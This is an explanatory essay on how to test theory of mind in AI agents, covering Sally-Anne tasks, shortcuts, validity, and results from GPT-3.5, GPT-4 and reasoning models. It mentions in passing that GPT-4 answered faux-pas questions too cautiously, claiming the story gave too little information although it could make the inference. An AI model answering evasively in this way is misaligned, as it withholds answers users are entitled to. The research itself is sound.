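# Testing theory of mind in AI agents before relying on it

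## What theory of mind is and when an AI agent needs it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions to others or oneself, and to use them to explain or predict what someone does or to choose one's own action. People rely on it constantly, mostly without noticing. For example, a driver who slows down because a pedestrian is staring at a phone has concluded that the pedestrian hasn't seen the car. Psychologists have studied the ability in children and animals since the late 1970s. More recently, researchers have tested it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and in AI agents, which use such models to act on someone's behalf. An agent that writes to people, schedules their time or bargains with them often has to work out what they know, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

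### The idea and its classic test

The term "theory of mind" comes from the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They said that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, so an observer has to infer them, and because the inferred states can be used to predict behaviour. Besides belief, the mental states they listed include intention, knowledge, doubt, guessing, pretending and liking.

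Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a person in difficulty, such as an actor struggling to get out of a locked cage. They then offered her several photographs, one of which showed the solution (here, a key). Sarah might pick the key because she thinks the actor wants to get out. But Premack and Woodruff saw that she could also be completing a familiar sequence, since keys go with locks, or choosing what she herself would do in the cage, so a correct choice doesn't show which process produced it. Tests of machines have the same problem, which contributes to a long dispute over what counts as real theory of mind.

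Later psychologists looked for a situation in which someone who ignores other minds will give a visibly different answer from someone who takes them into account. The false-belief task provides one: a character holds an outdated belief, and the subject must answer or act by that belief, not by the facts. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first version in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, simplified it for a study of autistic children, and their version, with two dolls called Sally and Anne, became the standard one. It goes like this:

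1. Sally puts a marble in her basket while Anne looks on.
2. Sally leaves.
3. Anne takes the marble out of the basket and hides it in her box.
4. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the marble move to the box and will act on what she believes. A child who reports where the marble is will say "the box". Sally's belief has to be false because, if she had watched the move, a child who tracks her belief would also say "the box", and the experimenter could not tell the two children apart. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning. A child who gets these two questions wrong has lost track of the story, so the answer about Sally means little.

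The task requires more than an understanding of belief. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child must also follow two characters through a narrative, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both the old location and the new one. Difficulty with any of these can cause someone to fail. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children everywhere go from consistently wrong to consistently correct answers, typically in the preschool years.

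### Beliefs about beliefs

Beliefs can be about other beliefs, and the order of a belief is the depth of this nesting. *OmniToM* (2026), a test set for language models, counts plain facts about the world as order zero. A slightly changed version of the marble story illustrates the higher orders. Sally has left the room, but she peeks through the keyhole and sees Anne move the marble. Anne does not notice her.

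- Order zero: the marble is in the box.
- First order: Sally thinks the marble is in the box.
- Second order: Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is in the basket.
- Third order: Sally thinks Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is in the basket.

The third-order belief would let Sally trick Anne, because Sally knows that Anne expects her to go to the basket. People can't comfortably reason much deeper than this. Premack and Woodruff put the limit at about four steps.

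Counting the layers in a question can overstate how much reasoning it takes. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone move a cake, and each of them sees the others watching. Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is? The question has four layers, but the answer is simply where the cake is now. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University, 2026), which gives this example, proposes counting the distinct events on which the layers rest. It calls this number the effective order, which is one for the cake question.

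By the same count, the third-order belief in the keyhole story has an effective order of two. What Sally thinks, and what Sally thinks Anne thinks, both depend on the moment when Anne moved the marble. What Sally thinks Anne thinks Sally thinks depends on an earlier moment, when Sally put the marble in the basket in front of Anne.

### An assistant, a colleague and a moved meeting

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a recent textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an AI agent roughly as a system that acts, observes the results, and adjusts. Such agents already manage emails and calendars, according to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). So the following case is an ordinary one.

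Tom has moved Thursday's client meeting from 3 p.m. to 10 a.m. His AI assistant can read his mail, his calendar and the team chat. Ruth, who is due to present at the meeting, spent Wednesday travelling. The calendar program sent everyone an automatic update, which Ruth has neither accepted nor declined. On Wednesday night she writes in the chat that she will finish her slides over lunch the next day. The assistant can tell her the new time, ask her something, or stay silent.

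The right choice depends on Ruth's epistemic state, meaning what she knows, believes or doesn't know. Neither the mail nor the calendar records this directly, but her remark about lunch makes sense only if she still expects to present at three. Tom's beliefs matter too. Because the update went out, he thinks Ruth knows the new time, so he will not tell her himself. An assistant that misses this second-order belief may wrongly rely on Tom to correct her mistake.

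Each of the three options can be a mistake. Suppose the assistant treats the automatic update as proof that Ruth knows, and stays silent. Ruth turns up after lunch with finished slides and finds that the client left at eleven. She has missed the presentation and may lose the client.

In another version of this case, Ruth proposed the new time to Tom herself over the phone, and the assistant can't see any record of the call. It tells her the new time, which she already knows. This wastes a few seconds of her time and mildly irritates her. If it happens every day, she will stop reading the assistant's messages, including important ones.

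Asking can also fail, though it looks like a safe middle course. In the first version, where Ruth has not seen the update, suppose the assistant asks whether she is all set for the client meeting. Ruth, thinking the meeting is at three o'clock, truthfully says yes. The assistant takes this as confirmation and does nothing more. Ruth misses the meeting, just as she would have if the assistant had stayed silent, and Tom now has a written assurance that she was ready. A better question would have mentioned ten o'clock, but that would have told her the new time. An assistant therefore needs some idea of what the other person believes even to choose a question.

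A needless message takes seconds to read, while a missed meeting can take weeks to repair, so an assistant that always announced the new time would avoid most of the damage without reasoning about Ruth. In a small office that may well be the better design. An agent needs theory of mind when the best action depends on what someone else knows or wants, no record settles the matter, and a blanket rule would cause too many problems. Blanket rules cause more problems when an agent handles hundreds of messages a day, or when some information is not for everyone. If Tom moved the meeting because of a hospital appointment, he may want Ruth to learn the new time but not the reason.

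Theory of mind may also help in rare situations. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that machines need it to explain why people behave as they do and to predict their behaviour in unusual cases, where past data are thin. (He also criticises the field for working for years without a rigorous definition of what it is trying to build.) For example, an assistant might learn from past meetings that people who get an update nearly always turn up on time. This pattern works on most days but fails on the day Ruth is travelling. Testing is needed to find out whether reasoning about her beliefs does better in such cases, and Cuzzolin treats how theory of mind could make up for missing observations as an open question.

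### The parts that share the work

Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a harness, although people speak of "the AI" as if it were one thing. The harness is the code that wraps around the model and controls how the system calls it. It assembles the input, processes the answers, calls outside tools, tracks the state of the task, and repeats the cycle until the task is done. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines agents similarly, but uses the term "scaffolding software" instead of "harness" and allows for larger systems in which software coordinates several sub-agents.

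Any of five components may contribute to the assistant's handling of Ruth.

| Component | What it does | Possible contribution in Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Reads text and generates text, including inferences and plans | Connects "over lunch tomorrow" with a three o'clock start |
| Prompt | Supplies the model with instructions and the current material | Contains a rule to check what people already know before writing to them |
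| Memory | Keeps information from earlier steps or sessions | Holds the fact that Ruth was travelling on Wednesday |
| Belief tracker | Keeps an explicit record of who has seen or heard what | Lists three o'clock as the last time Ruth is known to have seen |
| Planner | Compares possible actions and selects one | Weighs a needless message against a missed meeting |

Many agents have no separate belief tracker or planner, so the language model does that work itself. Where a separate tracker exists, it can take over much of the reasoning. *Beyond Belief Nesting* presents a method called HOPTRACE, in which a language model reads the story once and turns it into chronological records of what happened, who had access to it, and who was aware of whose access. An ordinary program with fixed rules then searches the records and answers questions such as "where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble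 is?" A correct answer depends on both the model's reading of the story and the program's rules, so it would be inaccurate to credit the language model alone.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

Suppose Tom asks the assistant when Ruth thinks the meeting starts, and it replies "at three". The assistant has shown literal theory of mind, which means correctly stating or predicting what another agent believes or will do. If it also sends Ruth the new time, it has shown functional theory of mind, which means choosing actions well given what another agent believes or does.

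Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Position*. They formally define the first as prediction error and the second as reward lost compared with the best possible response. Hardly anyone would separate the two in a human assistant, because someone who can say that Ruth has the wrong time will normally tell her. Riemer and colleagues argue that we cannot assume this link in a language model. The AI assistant could answer Tom's question perfectly and still fail to tell Ruth when it works through its task list an hour later, because the steps that select its actions don't use that answer.

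An assistant can also act correctly without being able to say what a person believes. If it had a fixed rule of announcing every change, it would tell Ruth the new time, but it might be unable to say what she believed before. Its action would be right only because the rule happened to suit this case. A tester could detect this by changing the facts so that the message is unwelcome or improper, and seeing whether the assistant's behaviour changes too. Only the action matters to Ruth, because an assistant that correctly identifies her belief but doesn't tell her the new time hasn't helped her get to the meeting.

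### What the evidence has to establish

Three terms from the science of testing apply to almost every kind of evidence. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing of interest. A test that asks what each speaker in an invented conversation believes has little construct validity if a model can pass it by naming the last place mentioned in the text.

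Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds when the same case, or an equivalent one, comes up again. The chance of repeated success falls faster than people tend to expect. If an assistant is right nine times out of ten and its errors are independent, it gets five such cases in a row right only 59% of the time.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can raise a system's score above what it would reach on unseen material, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that work together on AI testing. The risk is acute for the Sally-Anne task and similar tests because, as van Duijn and colleagues note, these stories are all over the internet along with their answers.

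The same guide separates construct validity from external validity, which is whether test results carry over to the real world. An assistant might really understand short stories about marbles and still lose track of what Ruth knows across four hundred emails.

Anyone deciding whether to leave Ruth's case to the assistant therefore has three questions to put to the evidence:

1. Does the agent succeed? It has to pick the right action in cases like Ruth's, and do so repeatedly.
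2. Will it still succeed when conditions change or someone works against it? Ruth may phrase her message differently, or a rival who wants her out of the room may write to the assistant that she has already heard.
3. Which part of the system earns the credit? If the belief tracker did the work, a new language model may leave the success intact, and an agent with the same model and no tracker may fail.

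## What a valid test has to show

An assistant can correctly answer questions about someone's beliefs without considering those beliefs, so even a perfect score on a hundred cases like Ruth's doesn't show that it can be trusted with the next hundred. Researchers disagree about what would show this, partly because they disagree about what it means to have theory of mind.

### The same answer by different routes

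Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that people who dispute whether language models "have" theory of mind often mean different things by it. Some mean that a model attributes the same mental states to others as a person would (behaviour-matching). Others mean that it also does so by the same kind of computation (computation-matching). Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with multiplication. A program that looks up products in a huge memorised table gives the same answers as a person who multiplies, but it isn't multiplying, and it has no answer for a pair of numbers outside the table.

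One well-known proposal about the human computation is that people have a rough theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and run it backwards from the action to the belief. In its probabilistic form this is Bayes' rule:

P(belief given action) is proportional to P(action given belief) × P(belief)

Ruth's message about finishing her slides over lunch can be worked through with invented numbers. Most people read calendar updates, so before the message the assistant assigns a 70% probability that Ruth knows about the change to ten o'clock and 30% that she still believes the time is three. She would have a 40% chance of writing such a message if she believed it was three, but only a 2% chance if she knew it was ten. Multiplying each starting probability by the corresponding chance of the message gives 0.12 for three o'clock and 0.014 for ten, so the probability that she believes it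 is three rises from 30% to about 90%.

A cruder assistant could reach the same conclusion by assuming that people who talk about working over lunch have missed the update. The two methods give different results when Ruth writes that she'll spend lunch on her slides for *Friday*. She might write that whatever she believes about Thursday's meeting, so the calculated probability stays near 30%, but the cruder assistant would still conclude that she has missed the update.

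According to Hu and colleagues, most positive findings about language models show that the models' answers match people's, while most negative findings come from studies that alter a familiar task to see whether a model reaches its answers the way a person does. Both sets of findings can therefore be correct. Hu and colleagues want tests to examine how a model computes its answers, because nobody can list every situation in which people use theory of mind, just as nobody can list every multiplication problem.

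But psychologists haven't agreed on how people work out what others are thinking. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that some psychologists think people apply a theory of how minds work, some think people imagine themselves in the other person's place, and some think people do both. So requiring a model to compute as people do means requiring it to match an unknown process.

### Passing without theory of mind

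Flaws in the test items can let a model pass without theory of mind. For example, the correct option in a multiple-choice test may share more words with the question than the wrong options. General knowledge can also let a model pass. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens.

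Hu and colleagues also describe a form of contamination that they call "training away". A company that offers a model only through its own servers can keep updating it, and the updates may train the model on the test items it failed. This would raise the score without changing the model's method, like adding each missed problem to a multiplication table. They recommend testing models that are no longer being updated, preferably open ones.

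Psychologists have had similar trouble with tests for people. Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, reviewed the classic tests and concluded that most of them do not require the participant to represent anyone else's mental state. They proposed two criteria for a proper test, which Tsui, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations*, later applied to 27 tasks:

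- **Mentalizing:** participants succeed because they infer mental states, and a simpler process such as learned association can't explain their success.
- **Non-merging:** participants have to keep the other person's mental state apart from their own. In practice the two states must differ, as Sally's belief about the marble differs from what the child knows.

A test for the office assistant can easily fail one of these criteria. Suppose every item asks when a colleague who has read the update thinks the meeting starts. The assistant can answer "ten" by reading the calendar, so the test fails the non-merging criterion. Now suppose the colleague in every item has missed the update. The assistant's knowledge and the colleague's belief differ, as the non-merging criterion requires, but the right answer is always the original time. A program that always prints the original time would score 100%,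 so this test fails the mentalizing criterion.

A better test mixes the cases so that the obvious shortcuts fail. The table shows how well three of these shortcuts would do on the question of when Ruth thinks the meeting starts.

| Situation | Ruth believes | Shortcut: give the calendar time | Shortcut: give the original time | Shortcut: go by her reply to the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth read the update and accepted it | 10 a.m. | Right | Wrong | Right |
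| Ruth has not replied, and plans to finish her slides over lunch | 3 p.m. | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Ruth has not replied, but she suggested ten o'clock herself in the chat | 10 a.m. | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ruth's mail program accepted the update automatically, and she plans to finish her slides over lunch | 3 p.m. | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Each of these shortcuts scores 50%. The items in which Ruth knows the right time serve as controls, though they would be useless alone because they don't separate her belief from the assistant's own. An assistant using the lunch association described earlier would still get all four items right. To detect this, the tester needs a fifth item, such as the one about Friday's slides, and there may be other shortcuts the tester hasn't thought of.

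The test can also use a true belief, as when the other person knows something the assistant doesn't. Suppose the assistant knows that Tom moved the meeting while he was on the phone with Ruth, but can't see the new time. If it asks Ruth rather than a colleague who wasn't on the call, it has distinguished what she knows from what it knows.

Some popular tests for humans also fail these criteria. In Reading the Mind in the Eyes, people look at photographs of eyes and choose a word for what the person is thinking or feeling. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* reports Quesque and Rossetti's view that this requires recognition and categorisation, but not representing a conflicting perspective. Quesque and Rossetti do accept false-belief tasks and Strange Stories, in which the participant explains why a character said something that isn't literally true.

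If Strange Stories and the eyes test, two tests of theory of mind, measured the same ability, people who did well on one should tend to do well on the other. But *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) cites an average correlation of only 0.089 between them across 27 samples, with a confidence interval that includes zero. So a test's long history in psychology is weak evidence that it measures theory of mind, even in people.

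### Is behaviour enough?

Some people think the search for the right computation is a mistake. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test of behaviour to answer whether machines can think. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can treat any system as having beliefs and desires if this lets us predict its behaviour well. On this view, an assistant that acts in every respect as if it understood what Ruth believes has theory of mind for all practical purposes. People judge each other the same way. Tom relies on Ruth because of what she does, though he has never examined the computations in her head.

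The opposing view is that success won't carry over to new situations unless the system has a general causal model of minds, meaning a model of how people come to believe things and how their beliefs and desires make them act. An assistant with such a model can work out what happens when Ruth reads half the update, or when someone tells her the wrong time as a joke. Without one, its success depends on the new case resembling an old one.

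Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a recent framework by Chen and colleagues that makes the same distinction for machine understanding in general. "Ability-based" accounts base understanding on behaviour and test results, while "model-based" accounts base it on suitable internal representations. A machine can count as understanding something by the first kind of account but not the second.

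A study of taxi routes, which van Duijn and colleagues discuss, shows why it is reasonable to worry that a model will fail in new situations. Researchers trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan until they could predict the next turn almost perfectly. When the researchers introduced valid but unusual detours, performance collapsed. The models' high accuracy on ordinary rides had hidden this weakness, along with the impossible streets and flyovers in the street map their predictions implied.

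The cause may have been the training data. In the same line of work, a model trained on randomly generated games of Othello passed the coherence tests, while one trained on championship games did not. Random games reach many positions that good players avoid. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that a model recovers a domain's structure to the extent that its training data require it. People's writing about each other probably resembles the championship games more than the random ones, since people write mostly about situations they find worth describing. If so, a language model could do well on common misunderstandings and badly on odd ones.

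People who care only about behaviour and people who insist on a causal model should want much the same test in practice, because both should treat transfer to new situations as the deciding evidence. A system that fails in unfamiliar cases does not act as if it had theory of mind, and those who insist on a causal model expect its effects to appear in the same cases.

AGENT, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues recommend, tests whether a model can apply a principle it has learned to a new scene. The model may learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The tester then shows it a character who can save effort by going through a hole in a barrier. Similarly, the office assistant could practise on calendar updates and then be tested on a case about who has seen the latest version of a contract.

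After a system passes, a behaviourist can accept the result and sample more cases. A defender of causal models will also want to look inside the system, because the untested cases always outnumber the tested ones. The philosopher John Searle went further and argued that no amount of successful behaviour establishes understanding. Even if he is right, that would not affect whether Ruth gets to her meeting.

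Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to dismiss a system that transfers well merely because it computes differently from humans. They agree that a lookup table of sums is not competent at addition, because it can't handle new sums, but a network that has learned a general method of adding is competent even if no human adds that way. Generality seems the right criterion for deciding whether to rely on an agent, because it protects the user. Similarity to humans would still be useful, because it would give testers more reason to interpret a model's score on a human test as they would a person's.

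### Why a human test can lose its meaning

When language models began to pass false-belief tests, the psychologist Michal Kosinski posed a dilemma (summarised in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025). Either the tests are valid and the models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists have to reconsider both the tests and their results with children. Tomer Ullman replied that we can keep the tests and still doubt that a model that passes them has theory of mind.

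An example from Hu and colleagues shows why a test that works for children may not work for a robot. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a red dot on a child's forehead and places the child in front of a mirror. A child who touches her own forehead has apparently recognised herself. But an engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and it would pass without recognising itself. The test assumes that the subject is unlikely to touch the dot for any other reason, which is reasonable for children but false for this robot.

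False-belief questions also assume that a test-taker who states a belief will act on it, as people usually do. This assumption lets a tester learn about conduct by asking a question. Riemer and colleagues found that it can fail for language models. In simple games, a model could predict its partner well and respond badly, or the reverse. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar failure outside social reasoning, where models can define a rhyme scheme such as ABAB but then make mistakes in using it that a person who knew the definition would not make.

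*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) measured the gap by giving models matching false-belief items as questions and as tasks that required planning and action. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of passing (the ratio of passes to failures) were about an eighth as high on the tasks. With a drop that size, a model that passed 90% of the questions would pass only about 53% of the tasks. But the study did not find a significant difference for GPT-5, which was also released in 2025. The gap therefore varies between models, and testers have to measure it for each agent.

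Van Duijn and colleagues list three possible reasons for such a gap. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it without prompting, or it may represent the other's belief without any connection to its choice of action. In Ruth's case a tester could try to tell these apart as follows:

1. The assistant fails to send Ruth the new time, so the tester asks it when she thinks the meeting starts. A wrong answer suggests that it can't work out her belief.
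2. If the answer is right, the tester runs the case again with an instruction to consider what Ruth believes before acting.
3. If the assistant now writes to Ruth, it had the ability and needed a reminder. If it still does nothing, its knowledge of her belief is probably not reaching the step that selects actions.

Such reminders help in some studies, which van Duijn and colleagues take as evidence that models often have the ability but don't use it.

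### Failing for the wrong reasons

A wrong answer can also mislead. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance, following the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets that standard in an experiment. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and one who panics in the exam performs badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily suspect language models of succeeding without competence but almost never consider that they might fail despite having it.

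They describe several ways in which a competent model can fail:

- **The task demands something extra.** One study tested whether models know that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". Models often did worse when the researchers asked them to judge the sentences than when the researchers simply compared the probabilities that the models gave to each. A tester could do the same with the Sally-Anne task, by comparing the probabilities of "basket" and "box".
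- **The model has too little room to compute.** Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can fail a problem on a short budget and solve it on a longer one.
- **Another process interferes.** A small network trained on arithmetic had already learned a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept spoiling its results.

The wording of a test can also push a model towards the wrong answer. Hu and colleagues discuss an item about a hard drive that holds audio files but is labelled "video files". The text introduces the label with "yet, confusingly". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, so she should believe him and expect audio. But "confusingly" suggests that someone in the story will be confused, and a model that follows this cue will get the item wrong. A puppet show of the same events would not contain the cue.

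A model that lacks knowledge about the physical world can also appear to lack theory of mind. Keller and Eisenmann report a study by Pi and colleagues of models' errors on altered false-belief stories, such as one where a misleadingly labelled bag is transparent. Many of the errors disappeared when the story made explicit that the character can see through the bag to its contents.

Comparisons with people are often unfair to the model. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which people seemed to beat language models at complicated nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When the models were given a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a related bias, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", of judging nonhumans against an inflated picture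 of what humans can do. The remedy is to give people the same test. Hu and colleagues report that when researchers did this with altered false-belief stories, people also did worse than on the originals, though not as badly as the models.

Results like these are hard to describe if theory of mind is something a system either has or lacks. Keller and Eisenmann argue that cognitive abilities come in degrees, and that one set of failures can't prove that an ability is absent. Quesque makes the same point about autistic people in The Transmitter's interview *The case for redefining 'theory of mind'*. He would describe them as less efficient at attributing mental states rather than as having "no theory of mind".

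For someone deciding whether to use an assistant, though, performance comes first. If the assistant could have worked out Ruth's belief with more time to think but didn't, she still misses the client. Hu and colleagues accept that an application that could harm its users may have to pass the strictest tests, even if these make many extra demands. A tester should therefore run the assistant with the same tools and thinking budget that it will have in the office. The reason for a failure matters when fixing it. If the thinking budget was too small, Tom can raise it. If the assistant can't keep Ruth's belief separate from what the calendar shows, a larger budget may only produce longer reasoning towards the wrong conclusion that she already knows.

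## Question tests borrowed from psychology

The argument over theory of mind in language models began with short stories like the one about Sally and Anne. A model reads a story and answers a question about what a character believes. Current models pass most of these tests, but small changes to a story can still make them fail, and researchers disagree about why.

### A claim and eight altered stories

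Kosinski reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) that an early version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of 40 false-belief tasks, GPT-3.5 solved 90%, and GPT-4 solved 95%. Nobody had designed the models to do this, and Kosinski suggested that the ability might have emerged as they got better at language.

Some of the tasks were versions of the Sally-Anne story. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is out. Other tasks used a container with the wrong label. In one of these, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", can't see inside it, and reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the correct answer, that she believes the bag is full of chocolate.

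In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) rewrote these two stories so that the label or the move should no longer mislead anyone. GPT-3.5 still attributed the false belief in all eight versions.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Probability it gave |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
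| Sam can't read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam to ignore the label, and she believes the friend | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
| The cat sits *on* the basket and then *on* the box | John thinks it is on the basket | 97% |
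| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks it is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the basket | 99% |

The version with "on" instead of "in" goes like this:

1. John puts the cat on the basket and goes to school.
2. Mark takes the cat off the basket, puts it on the box, and goes to work.
3. John comes back and looks around the room.

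The story adds that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away". This is still true, since he doesn't know who moved the cat or when. But the cat is in plain view, so he knows where it is once he looks around. A model that relies on the quoted sentence and ignores that John can see the cat will answer "basket".

GPT-3.5's answers also depended on details that have nothing to do with minds. In the story with the transparent bag, it wrongly said that Sam believes the bag holds chocolate, but it correctly favoured popcorn when completing the sentence "She loves eating". Ullman had at first reported an error there too, but later found that a double space in his prompt had been enough to change the answer to chocolate.

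Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average, just as failing to multiply 213 by 261 would suggest that a program had only memorised the products of small numbers. Kosinski replied that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and written eight stories that the model failed, which doesn't show how often it fails. He added that a model that fails on transparent containers may just not understand transparency. This explanation can't account for the error about Mark, who moved the cat himself, but Kosinski was right that someone had to measure the failure rate.

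### Controls and comparisons with people

Kosinski rebuilt his test in response to criticism. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), each of the 40 tasks has eight scenarios. Four are the false-belief story and three controls in which the character's belief is true, for example because Sam opens the bag and looks inside. The other four repeat these stories with the two objects or places swapped. Each scenario has one question about the facts and one about the belief, and a model solves the task only if it answers all 16 correctly.

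GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20% when he added the true-belief controls. It had evidently treated many characters as mistaken even when they weren't. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. Kosinski compares GPT-4's result with that of six-year-olds, but the comparison is rough because psychologists rarely score children so strictly.

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) measured failures on a larger scale in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, whose title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. They ran 15 models on six kinds of social-reasoning test and wrote up to four Ullman-style versions of each of Kosinski's stories. Scores fell on the altered stories. When a mislabelled container was transparent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time, whereas guessing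 at random between the two contents would be right 50% of the time. Results also varied greatly between tests. One model scored 96% on questions about the social behaviour of cartoon triangles and circles, but on a test of tactless remarks even the best model did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave people and language models the same tests in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They recruited 1,907 participants across their experiments and ran GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B 15 times on each test. People and models all scored close to 100% on false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and Strange Stories, and worse only at recognising a faux pas.

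The follow-up experiments on faux pas show that a score can mislead in either direction. In one story, Jill has just bought new curtains, and Lisa tells her they are horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't provide enough information. When the researchers instead asked whether it was *more likely* that she knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time, so it could make the inference but had answered the first question too cautiously.

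LLaMA2-70B, by contrast, beat people on the original test, where the right answer is always that the speaker didn't know. Strachan and colleagues then wrote some stories implying that the speaker did know and others giving no hint either way. LLaMA2-70B answered both kinds similarly, so its high score probably came from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know.

Another possible explanation for high scores is that the models saw the tests during training. Keller and Eisenmann report the criticism that GPT-4 probably had. However, Strachan and colleagues had written new items for every published test, with the same logic but different content, and GPT-4 did about as well on those. Kosinski also used newly written stories. So the models weren't simply recalling answers to particular items, but a model that has read thousands of stories in which someone leaves and an object moves could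 still recognize the plot when the names and objects are new.

*ToMBench* (2024) is a larger test set that researchers wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. According to Keller and Eisenmann, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on its tasks.

### Reasoning models fail two stories

The studies above predate reasoning models. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn tested four of them (Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini), as well as Claude with its reasoning switched off. They took most of their tests from *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), a comparison of 11 earlier models with children aged seven to ten.

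All of the models got full marks on first-order Sally-Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini made a mistake on the second-order ones. On Strange Stories, they all explained lies, pretence, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings correctly, but a few lost marks on sarcasm and double bluffs.

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so de Haan and colleagues wrote a new story for each of his alterations. They report results for seven, with two questions per story. On five of these stories, the reasoning models earned between 8.5 and 10 of the 10 available points, while Claude without reasoning earned 7. The remaining two stories, which they label 2A and 2B, defeated nearly everyone:

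- **2A:** While Adu is at school, Lin moves a flower from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium.
- **2B:** While Adu is at school, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase.

In each story Adu comes back and enters the room, and the model has to say where he will look for the flower and where he thinks it is. GPT-5 earned half marks on 2A, and all the other scores on these two stories were zero. In a summary of its reasoning about 2B, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

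De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust without giving them a new kind of theory of mind. The comparison between Claude with and without reasoning supports this but uses very few items. Each alteration has only one story, so a single badly worded story can make a whole type of reasoning look absent.

### A familiar plot or a failure to see

The models may have failed because they recognised the plot and supplied its usual ending. Claude's remark about a classic task fits this explanation, as does GPT-3.5's earlier mistake about Mark.

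Stronger evidence comes from figures that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from another study. The figures are for ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of Sally-Anne-like stories with both false-belief and true-belief questions. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3-mini got 62.5% of the false-belief questions and 65.5% of the true-belief questions right. At high effort, it got 99.5% and 28.5%. Its average stayed at 64%, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the change. The extra reasoning seems to have led o3-mini to treat nearly every character as mistaken. o1 did not get worse on true beliefs with more effort, but even at its best it got only 49% of them right, compared with 97% of the false beliefs.

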